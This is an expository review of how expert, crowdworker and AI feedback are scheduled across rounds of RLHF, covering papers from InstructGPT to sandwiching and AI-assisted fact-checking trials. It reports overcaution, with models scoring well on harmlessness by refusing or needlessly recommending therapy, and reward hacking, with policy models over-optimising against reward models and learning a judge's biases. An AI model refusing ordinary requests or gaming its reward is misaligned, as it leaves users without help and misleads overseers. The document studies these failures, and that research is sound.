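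The InstructGPT procedure allowed for repeated rounds, but most of the comparisons covered answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The comparisons are therefore a poor record of how judging changes as training continues. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the particular contractors, and found that people who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This suggests that the preference did not come from individual taste, but it is weak evidence that the judgments were accurate, because the new contractors could easily have missed the same errors as the old ones.

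### More rounds and closer choices at Meta

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches containing more than a million comparisons. Later batches were generally bigger because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones got faster, so the rater pool changed here too.

As the model improved, annotators said much more often that one answer was only negligibly better or that they were unsure, and less often that one was significantly better. Meta attributed this to annotators now choosing between two equally good answers, which is probably true in many cases. But a rater who misses a serious error in one of two polished answers may also call them equal, and Meta's figures don't separate these cases from real ties.

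If two answers that ordinary raters consider nearly tied really are equally good, expert labels on them are mostly a waste of money, but if one contains an error those raters missed, the comparison is among the most valuable an expert could make. To find out how often each happens, a developer could give a few hundred near-ties to two experts each, working separately. The experts would agree only about half the time on real ties, unless they shared a taste for something like longer answers, and should agree much more often on pairs with a hidden error. Anthropic excluded every comparison where the crowdworker had chosen the weakest level of preference. That probably removed a lot of noise, but it may also have removed many of the cases where an expert had something to add.

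*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference annotations. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where the model was still weak. Judging therefore became harder partly because Meta chose harder questions. A developer that chooses prompts this way can bring in a pharmacist when it adds difficult pharmacology prompts, so it doesn't have to guess in advance which round will need experts.

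Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but trained the policy model only on the latest batches. For the policy model it used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Wolf and colleagues later found that pooling data this way to train the reward model worked best in simulation.

Annotators in the Llama 3 programme could also improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the answer. For part of the data, this produced a ranking of three answers, with the edited version first, then the original choice, then the rejected one.

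Editing seems particularly promising for experts. Comparing two answers that both recommend a toxic dose gives no information about the dose. If a pharmacist corrects only the dose in one of them, the reward model gets a pair that differs only in that respect. The expert still has to notice the problem, but an AI model can do some of the rewriting. This is a fairly safe use of AI assistance because the expert can check the result against their own instruction.

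### What developers have disclosed more recently

Two papers from 2025 describe different ways of dividing the work between experts, other annotators and AI systems. One of them, *PLLuM*, covers a family of Polish language models. All annotators went through a calibration phase, and only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels could start live work. Prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics went only to annotators from NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethical annotation and safety auditing.

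This saves expert time, since one set of expert labels can screen any number of annotators. The more specialised raters are also assigned by topic rather than by training round. However, an annotator who matches the experts on the calibration answers may not match them on the answers a better model writes six months later. Repeating the test on new answers would deal with this, but would take some more expert time.

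*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of reward models built with both human and AI labels. The guideline for human annotators covers the use of language models and web search. AI labellers receive nearly the same guideline, along with up to eight similar comparisons as examples. They also receive notes on each pair, including how objective the question is, what a good answer should have, and how to judge it.

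Such notes work much like a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking an answer. If experts wrote the criteria, a few hours of their time could guide thousands of AI judgements. But a wrong or missing criterion would affect all of those judgements in the same way, so I would still want an unassisted audit.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also replaced its weaker AI labellers with newer models as the project went on. This was reasonable, but it creates the same difficulty Anthropic had with its changing crowdworkers. If the labels improve between rounds, it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the new labeller and how much from the new answers. To separate the two, a developer that upgrades an expert's assistant between rounds would need to run the old and new versions on some of the same comparisons.

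Neither paper is a good guide to what the largest AI companies do with their current models. Lambert observes that nobody has published the balance of human and AI data for the latest models, so outsiders can't tell how much expert judgement goes into them. Even the more open papers don't appear to report how often experts and ordinary raters disagree about answers from the same round, or how an assistant changes experts' choices as the policy model improves. A developer would need those figures to decide when to switch from unaided to assisted experts.

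### AI feedback from the start

The main alternative to the two-stage schedule is to have an AI system make many of the comparisons from the start. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published later in 2022, popularized this approach. The model revises its own answers to follow a written set of principles, and the reward model learns from a mixture of human and AI preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports that the resulting assistant was better than one trained only by supervised learning, but that Anthropic's experiment didn't directly compare AI feedback with human feedback.

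*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared AI feedback with human feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The AI labeller was Google's PaLM 2 Large, and the policy model was a much smaller version of PaLM 2. For each label, the researchers showed the labeller both answers and measured the probability it gave to each. They repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results, because the order affected the labeller's choice.

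The table shows how often human evaluators preferred the first model in each pair. The baseline had no training on preferences for the task.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a labeller the size of the policy model, against baseline | 68% | not reported |
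| Direct AI scoring against baseline | 74% | 66% |

For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline. These ratings did not cover whether the answers were useful, so they don't establish a clear win for AI feedback. Bai and colleagues had found that a model could score well on harmlessness just by refusing, and that some of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user sounded slightly unhappy. A model trained with an AI labeller that favours caution could score well on this test for the same reason.

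The human feedback in the dialogue experiments came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose choices matched the researchers' only 63% of the time. The experiments therefore show that an AI labeller can replace crowdworkers on everyday conversation, which weakens the case for paying crowdworkers in the early rounds. Matching a specialist on specialist questions is much harder. The researchers also checked how well the AI labeller agreed with people, but for summaries they used only comparisons where the human annotator was highly confident. Those are probably the easier ones, and later training rounds contain fewer of them.

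For the direct scoring in the last row of the table, the developers have a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy model trains, instead of training a reward model on AI comparisons. They average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the language model gives to each. This avoids one expense of iterated RLHF, which is stopping to collect new comparisons when the reward model becomes outdated.

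In this arrangement, the labeller scores new answers throughout training but keeps missing the same kinds of errors. For helpful dialogue, the policy started from the same model that scored its answers, and training still improved them. This may work because recognising a good everyday answer is easier than writing one. That wouldn't help the model judge an answer about a drug interaction it has no information on.

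The researchers also tried combining human and AI feedback, and saw no improvement over human feedback alone, although they thought other ways of combining them might work. Their human labels covered the same ordinary tasks as the AI labels, so each may have added little to the other. A developer with a limited budget for experts would do better to use AI feedback on conversations and summaries, where it has matched crowdworkers, and to use experts on prompts where the AI labeller and a specialist often disagree.

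## Simulations with a stronger model in the expert's place

Hiring experts for several rounds of training is expensive, so researchers often use a stronger AI model in the expert's place. A simulated expert can judge a hundred thousand answers, so researchers can compare a run that uses a few thousand expert judgements with one that uses as many as training requires. The set-up is a form of sandwiching, with the policy model weaker than the model that judges it.

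Experiments like these can show how much a small number of expert judgements can help, but they reveal little about how people judge when tired or unsure. The simulated expert in the experiments below also has no assistant, so the results are mostly relevant to the first stage of the two-stage proposal.

### How Ye and Benton's loop works

Ye and Benton chose two tasks with no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged. In both tasks, the judge stood in for the expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then scored it out of 100.

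Ye and Benton mainly used a second copy of the policy model to score answers, instead of a reward model that returns only a number. The copy reads an answer, writes its own critique and then gives a score. It starts out no more capable than the model it judges, so the expert has to supply whatever judgement the copy lacks.

The researchers tried two ways of passing on that judgement. The first changes only the reward model's instructions:

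1. The current policy model writes answers, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The researchers turn the critiques into several candidate grading prompts and keep the three whose scores agree best with the expert's.
3. The policy model trains for 50 steps against the combined score from those three prompts.
4. The expert scores 100 new answers. If the average has dropped by a standard deviation or more since the last check, the loop returns to step 1. Otherwise training continues.

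The expert spends very little effort here on teaching. Each rubric is based on ten graded answers, while choosing between rubrics for the stories took 800 graded answers and each check took another 100.

The second way is to fine-tune the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. These reward models were more robust, so Ye and Benton dropped the regular checks and updated the models at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps.

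They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

All of these scores come from the expert. The best score comes from a run in which the expert scored every training answer, on the order of 100,000. That run raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans before the answers became too repetitive and the researchers stopped it manually. A method that recovers 80% of the gap on stories has therefore gained about 31 points.

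### What the expert labels bought

| How the reward model learned from the expert | Expert labels | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Only to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | About 3,000 for stories | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Graded examples in the prompt, different for each task | About 5,000 for stories | About 35% | No improvement |
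| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 6,000, then 3,000 per update | – | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | About 80% | – |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% | – |
| Fine-tuning on critiques alone | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% | – |

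Prompting helped fairly little. Rubrics improved the stories, but nearly all of the gain came in the first couple of rounds, and later rubrics could not make the reward model agree with the expert again. For research plans, Ye and Benton describe the result as recovering up to 35% of the gap with 30 times fewer expert labels. This does not look like a saving compared with the first row, where Haiku recovered 39% with no rubric at all.

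Fine-tuning is much more promising. On stories, it recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer labels than the benchmark run, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. On research plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer labels.

When Ye and Benton trained a reward model on the scores alone, with as many labels as in the largest fine-tuning run, the policy model over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. Each update brought the reward model's scores back towards the expert's, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

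Using the expert's critiques without the scores worked as well as training on both together. For the last row of the table, the researchers showed the reward model the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique and trained on the rest. This result is encouraging for work with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a legal memo than to decide whether it deserves a 62 or a 66. Even Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly.

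### The large first batch

Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter reward model on a small number of critiques made it agree less with the expert than it had before fine-tuning. Agreement rose well above the starting point only after training on more critiques, with several passes over them, so Ye and Benton recommend collecting a large batch of expert labels before the policy model starts training.

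This is probably the best support these simulations offer for using experts early. The published savings imply that the benchmark run on stories used roughly 150,000 labels, while the fine-tuning runs used from about 7,500 to about 50,000. Those totals match a first batch followed by three updates, which would put 40% of the expert labels in the first batch.

At two hours per answer, human experts would need 6,000 hours to write 3,000 critiques, twice the whole budget in the earlier worked example. Even at 30 minutes each, they would need 1,500 hours. Ye and Benton didn't report a fine-tuning run that started with fewer than 3,000 critiques, so the smallest batch that would work is unclear.

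Early labels were not enough on their own, though. In a separate test, the researchers used the reward model from each round to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which was trained only on stories by the untrained model, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on the early stories, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training. A developer who spends the whole expert budget in round one would probably have the same problem.

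The results for research plans are less encouraging about later rounds. Over-optimisation was more sudden, and further updates often failed to bring the reward model much closer to the expert, although fine-tuning still recovered the full gap.

A reward model that has learned to write critiques like an expert's is also close to being the assistant that the second stage needs, and a developer could show its critiques to the experts in later rounds. But the policy model has just been trained for hundreds of steps to score well with this reward model, so its remaining errors will tend to be the ones the reward model misses. A separately trained assistant would be safer, or at least one that has learned from fresh expert critiques of the latest answers.

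Ye and Benton acknowledge that they studied two tasks and ran each method with only one or two random seeds, and that runs with identical data varied noticeably. They also acknowledge that the expert model's judgements simplify what people would prefer.

Another weakness is that the same model supplied the labels and judged whether training had worked. If Claude Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of ending, the policy model can learn to write that ending, and the gap recovered increases. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently a developer can pass on an expert's judgement, including its mistakes.

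### Keeping old labels and starting again

Expert labels are expensive, so it matters whether labels from round one are still useful in round four. Wolf and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this, and their results favoured pooling the labels and restarting the policy model each round.

The models were small by current standards. The policy model had 410 million parameters and the standard reward model had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model made the choices in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The researchers repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds, which is better than most work in this area.

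Most of the differences appear as curves of the larger model's score against how far the policy model had moved from its starting point (the KL divergence). After a single round of labels, the score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, eventually falling below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergences with all three ways of reusing the data. Pooling the data led most clearly at divergences between about 50 and 200.

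Part of the advantage of pooling is having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons as one trained only on the latest round. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all the rounds but kept the total equal to that of the latest round, the result was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Old labels therefore don't seem especially informative, but they are still worth keeping because the developer has already paid for them.

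Averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far gave no clear improvement over using only the latest one.

The choice of starting point for the policy model made a bigger difference:

| Where the policy model starts each round | What happened over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original model | Most reliable, with steady improvement |
| Partway between the previous round's start and end | Improved on average, but could not rescue badly over-optimised runs |
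| The end of the previous round | Over-optimised again in round two, and average score never rose above zero in rounds three and four |

Restarting takes computing time but no expert time, which makes it attractive when experts are the main expense. It also keeps the old labels useful, because a restarted policy model produces answers like those from earlier rounds before it produces better ones, and the pooled labels cover all of these stages.

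Ye and Benton mostly continued training from the previous round's model, which worked, although their cheaper runs on stories became unstable in later rounds. This can be reconciled with Wolf and colleagues' result. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps in every round whether or not the policy model had started to over-optimise, so runs that continued often started from an over-optimised model. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned reward models were more robust, so their policy models carried less over-optimisation into the next round. A developer who can't be sure of stopping before the policy model over-optimises should probably restart.

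Average scores also hid some of the divergence between the small and large reward models. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores, they found that the two models diverged again late in every round. An unassisted audit that samples answers at random could miss this. It would make sense to send experts extra answers that the reward model scores highest, since training pushes the policy model toward them.

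### Choosing which answers to label

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to ask the expert only for comparisons that the reward model would learn from. In the work described so far, the expert judged whatever examples came up.

Their policy model was a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. On top of their reward model they added 100 small networks, trained on the same choices but from different random starting weights. Such networks tend to agree only where the data is enough to determine the prediction. For every prompt, the policy model generated 16 answers, which made 120 possible pairs. Each network predicted how likely the rater was to prefer one answer in a pair over the other, and the rater saw the pair on which the predictions varied most.

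In one example, the task is to classify a remark about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so choosing between them provides no information. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but they do so by extending fitted curves well past the data.

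The tenfold saving can't be applied directly to iterated RLHF, because the comparison method collected all its labels on the original model's answers and trained once. Some of the saving therefore comes from updating the model while labels are still being collected. The researchers also ran a version that retrained from scratch after every 25,600 choices, which is closer to what Anthropic did in 2022, and one that updated after every 64 choices but showed raters random pairs. Both beat the one-shot method by a wide margin. The tenfold figure doesn't separate the benefit of choosing which pairs to show raters from the benefit of updating often.

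With frequent updates, earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

The raters were also simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied every label immediately. Human raters would slow the process. If an expert needs two hours per answer, or four per comparison, 64 experts working at once would take half a working day to label a batch. Collecting 20,000 choices would take about 310 batches, or more than 150 working days. Larger batches would be faster but would lose some of the benefit of constant updating.

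A more basic worry is that disagreement between the 100 networks shows where the reward model is unsure but tends to miss where it is confidently wrong. The networks learn from the same labels and share most of the underlying reward model. If they have all learned to treat a confident citation as a good sign, they will agree about an answer whose citation is misleading, and the expert will never see that answer. A developer using this method with experts would want to reserve part of the budget for pairs chosen at random.

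Ye and Benton also tried to pick the most useful answers. They chose those on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most, or those on which the model disagreed most with the expert, but neither method did better than random selection. They were choosing about ten answers to put in a prompt, while Asghari and colleagues were choosing thousands of comparisons to train on, so careful selection may help only when many examples are selected.

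### AI labels first, people second

The two-stage proposal starts with people and adds AI later. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order. An AI system labels everything, and people then correct the labels most likely to be wrong.

GPT-4o first picks the better answer in every comparison. The researchers train a reward model on those picks, then rank the same comparisons by how much higher it scores GPT-4o's choice than the other answer. Where GPT-4o's choice scores much higher, they keep the label. Where the other answer scores much higher, they flip the label without human review. People judge comparisons next to the flipped ones in the ranking, where the scores are close or the other answer's is slightly higher. A new reward model then trains on the kept labels and the human ones, with each human label counted four times, and the cycle repeats. To save more effort,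 the researchers run this process on a random quarter of the data and use the final reward model to label the rest.

The tests used Anthropic's 2022 conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on the conversations and 78.8% on the summaries. With human labels on 6% of the conversations (still about 9,700 comparisons) and 7% of the summaries, the reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0%.

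Next they trained a small language model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with those the same model gave before preference training.

| Labels used | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
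| Human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The human labels were necessary. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the conversations was about 76% after five rounds without human labels, compared with about 88% with them. Accuracy also stayed at about 76% when human labels were added without the extra weight and without filtering out doubtful AI labels. A few thousand expert corrections could easily have little effect among a hundred thousand AI labels unless the developer takes similar steps.

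Xu and colleagues found that targeted labels beat a full set of human labels, which is surprising but hard to interpret because of how they define a human label. They trained a reward model on the original crowdworker labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout the experiment, and no people judged answers while it ran.

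The researchers altered the labels because the originals are noisy, and a model trained on the altered ones did better. But this means a reward model has already approved the "human" judgements, so a method that uses a reward model to find mistakes is bound to score well against them. The researchers also needed every original human label to build the standard, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer starting with none could get the same result with 6% of the human labels.

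### Do easy tasks tell us anything about expert work?

We can learn a little from these simulations about using experts, mostly about where they might fit in. Xu and colleagues designed the method partly for companies that allow only their own subject specialists to see their data, so scarce expert time is part of the motivation. There is no obvious reason to have a pharmacist judge a comparison that any capable AI system would get right.

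However, the method depends on the AI labeller's mistakes looking unusual. GPT-4o was right on roughly three-quarters of these comparisons, and the reward model could learn the general pattern and detect exceptions. Suppose that on medical questions an AI labeller consistently prefers answers that quote a standard dose, even for patients with kidney disease. The reward model would learn that preference as part of the pattern and strongly support those choices, so they would go into the group that nobody checks.

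Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a sample from that group, less than 0.1% of the data, to confirm that the labeller understands the task. This would catch a labeller that was very bad at pharmacology, but would probably miss one that was good at it apart from a dangerous error it made repeatedly.

I wouldn't take 6–7% as an estimate of how much expert labour a specialist subject needs. The right figure depends on how often the AI labeller is confidently wrong, which a developer can find out only by having experts judge some of the comparisons that look easy. This is more or less an argument for a small stage in which experts label unaided before the AI does, even if most of the labels then come from AI.

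The experiment also differs from iterated online RLHF in the usual sense, because its rounds relabel a fixed set of answers and the policy model trains only at the end. It therefore doesn't test whether people could keep up with an AI labeller's mistakes as the answers changed.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Xu and colleagues had a fixed set of comparisons to label, whereas a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on getting more labels and how much on getting better ones. Mallen and Belrose studied that choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using simple yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

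Good labels cost 1 unit and cheap ones a tenth of that. The cheap labels came from a very small language model, and the model learning from them, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on the cheap labels first and the good ones second. How best to split the money depended on how much there was:

| Budget in units | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| 64 or less | Cheap labels only |
| About 256 to 1,000 | A mixture |
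| More than about 1,000 | Good labels only, or very nearly |

In one set of tests with a budget of 257 units, the best mixture was about 90% cheap labels, or around 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones. Each kind took up roughly half the budget. The model learns what the task is from the cheap labels, but after a while another cheap label adds almost nothing, and the good labels correct the remaining errors.

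This gives some support to using crowdworker or AI labels before expert ones, at least on a tight budget. With a large budget, the best strategy was to buy good labels from the start. The three regimes also depend on the assumption that good labels can later correct the mistakes in cheap ones. As discussed earlier, this may not hold in online training.

Choosing examples by uncertainty helped here too, but only at the lower end of the middle range of budgets. When Mallen and Belrose used the high-quality labels on questions where the model was closest to 50–50 after training on the cheap labels, accuracy at a budget of 257 units rose from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

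They caution that their tasks have only two possible answers and that none of the benchmarks was reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%, the level a drug-interaction checker would need. They also say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts.

### What is known about the size of the policy model

The two-stage proposal is about very large policy models, but the policy models in these simulations are small. Those with published sizes have between 410 million and 9 billion parameters. There is little evidence on the effect of size, and it is more about parameter count than about whether raters can still judge the answers.

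The size of the policy model may not affect over-optimisation much. Wolf and colleagues justify using a small policy by citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which found that policy size did not change the shape of the over-optimisation curve. Reward model size matters more. Wolf and colleagues cite the same paper's finding that larger reward models lead to less over-optimisation, and their own results agree. A reward model with 160 million parameters consistently outperformed one with 70 million, especially when they combined reward models from several rounds. At the larger size, combining reward models worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

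According to Asghari and colleagues, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that current methods gained very little from substantially more preference data. Asghari and colleagues treat this as a fault in the methods, since their own curves keep rising as far as they tested. But they used only one size of policy model, so their results don't show whether a larger one would need more labels or fewer.

Mallen and Belrose report the most relevant result. On a set of exam-style questions, 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten good labels, though the comparison isn't clean because it had already been through a lot of other training and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have helped. Mallen and Belrose call these results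 weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples.

Ye and Benton's results fit the same pattern. With a first batch of 3,000 labels, Haiku 4.5 recovered the whole gap and Qwen3-8B about 80% of it. But Haiku's task was different, and its gap was much smaller.

If the pattern holds, it favours experts and complicates the case for assistance. A very large model that learns a task from a few hundred examples gains little from thousands more, and is limited mainly by the accuracy of the examples. The earlier calculation of when assistance is worthwhile assumes that extra labels keep adding information, which might not be true for a model that learns this quickly. If it isn't, assistance would have to make experts more accurate, since making them faster would be much less useful.

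All of this evidence also comes from settings where a person or model has reliably better judgement than the policy model. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 is a far stronger judge of stories than Qwen3-8B. A very large policy model, however, may be nearly as capable as the experts who judge it, or more capable in some areas. One way to study this would be to train a series of increasingly strong policy models against the judgements of a fixed simulated expert, with a still stronger model checking the results. The point at which the expert's scores began to diverge from the checker's would roughly indicate when unaided judgement stops being enough.

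## Trials with non-specialist raters who use an AI assistant

Trials with human raters can show how AI advice changes a person's judgement, which the simulations could not. Most of these trials use people with no qualification in the subject. They are easier to recruit than experts, and researchers can check their ratings against known answers.

### Sandwiching and two trials from 2022

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from GPT-3 without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. They are in the position that experts will be in once models outperform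 them, except that in these trials experts can still check the result.

Samuel Bowman led an early test of the idea at Anthropic in 2022. He and his colleagues simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not train it, and by using answer keys instead of experts. One group answered exam questions, some at professional level. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

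| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People with the model clearly beat both people alone and the model alone. But each figure for people comes from only four participants. Both groups started with five, and Anthropic dropped one person from each because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. Sandwiching requires participants who are weaker than the model, so dropping them was reasonable. But it also removed the two people who most resembled experts, and the published results don't show whether the model would have helped them.

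Participants saw the correct answer after each question, but raters in RLHF would not. Several learned to ask the model for facts or quotations before asking for its answer, and one said this helped them avoid getting "primed into believing false answers".

The model also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, only 81% of its answers were right. A developer who gives confident ratings more weight should recheck that weighting after introducing an assistant.

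In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied the narrower task of finding faults in summaries. In this OpenAI experiment, some raters saw eight AI-written critiques and others saw none. People had written some of the summaries to mislead, planting a flaw that was meant to be hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it.

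Raters might have accepted whatever the assistant suggested, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They judged 71% of the critiques from assisted raters to be valid, and 73% of those from unaided raters. With assistance, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the work took only slightly longer. This is good evidence that the assistant helped people find real faults, though they still missed the planted fault more than half the time.

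It is less clear that better fault-finding leads to better comparisons. Saunders and colleagues tried a comparison task first and found it harder to work with. With critiques, raters gave the model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. If assistance lowered the ratings of both answers in a pair by the same amount, the comparison would stay the same. If the assistant was better at criticising one style of answer than another, the comparison could get worse.

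The measurements also suggested that large models could recognise some flawed summaries without being able to explain the flaw. An assistant could still give the rater a verdict or a score for these summaries, but the rater would have to trust it without an explanation.

### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues tested scores and verdicts of this kind on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority view counted as correct. The ordinary raters came from the recruitment site Prolific and were screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could search the web.

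In the first round, 475 people worked without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same round). The AI fact-checker, which the researchers built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 87.7% of the time. If a developer had to use either the human raters or the AI for every sentence, the AI would be the better choice.

But the AI's advantage disappeared on sentences where its runs disagreed. The researchers therefore accepted its rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority vote of the human raters. For a sentence with about 33 valid runs, which was the average, this meant using the human vote when 20 or fewer runs agreed.

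| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct | Rating used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 (92.4%) | – | AI |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | about 169 (60.5%) | about 200 (71.3%) | People |

The AI gets about 1,513 sentences right in the first group and people get about 200 right in the second. Together that makes 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%. The gain over using the AI alone is:

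gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Here it is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, which amounts to 30 more correct ratings. At the first round's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, each additional correct rating took about two hours of human work, and probably more, since these sentences were harder. That may be worthwhile with crowdworkers, but a developer would need a stronger reason to have five or six pharmacists vote on every uncertain answer.

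The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In iterated RLHF, a developer would have to reset the threshold as the policy model's answers changed.

Routing also leaves about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors uncorrected, because its confidence on those sentences was above the threshold and no person would see them. Even if raters judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would reach only about 93.5%. That may be good enough for a single evaluation, but in RLHF the unassisted audit would need to include answers that the AI rated with high confidence.

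### Evidence without a verdict

Next, Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. Each rater was in only one of ten groups, nine with some form of assistance and one without. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for the unaided group and four of the assisted groups.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
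|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate between two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is not a published figure. It follows from the other two numbers in the row and the share of sentences that the AI got right.)

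When the AI gave a verdict with reasoning, people's accuracy rose by about 15 points where the AI was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, most of the benefit disappeared. Adding a confidence score did not fix this, and a verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. A verdict shown alone did not make people significantly less accurate where the AI was wrong, so the over-reliance seems to come from combining a verdict with something that makes it more convincing.

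The evidence condition gave raters quotations from web pages but no verdict on the answer. Suppose the assistant finds a guideline saying that patients with severe kidney disease need a lower dose, but wrongly marks an answer that gives them the standard dose as accurate. A rater who sees the verdict can accept it without checking the guideline, while a rater who sees only the guideline has to work out what it means for the answer and may notice the error.

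This explanation seems plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, without checking whether the evidence was correct. Every assisted group read that the information might be misleading, so warnings weren't enough to prevent over-reliance.

The advantage of evidence is also less certain than it may appear from the table. Evidence was the only one of the nine forms of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 19%.

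The kind of assistance that works best on uncertain cases may not work best on easier ones. If people kept reacting in the same way, showing verdicts and reasoning would lead to higher accuracy than showing evidence alone once the AI was right on about 74% of the cases. I don't think this would be a good reason to show verdicts to experts during RLHF, because the experts would share more of the assistant's mistakes even though their average accuracy would be higher.

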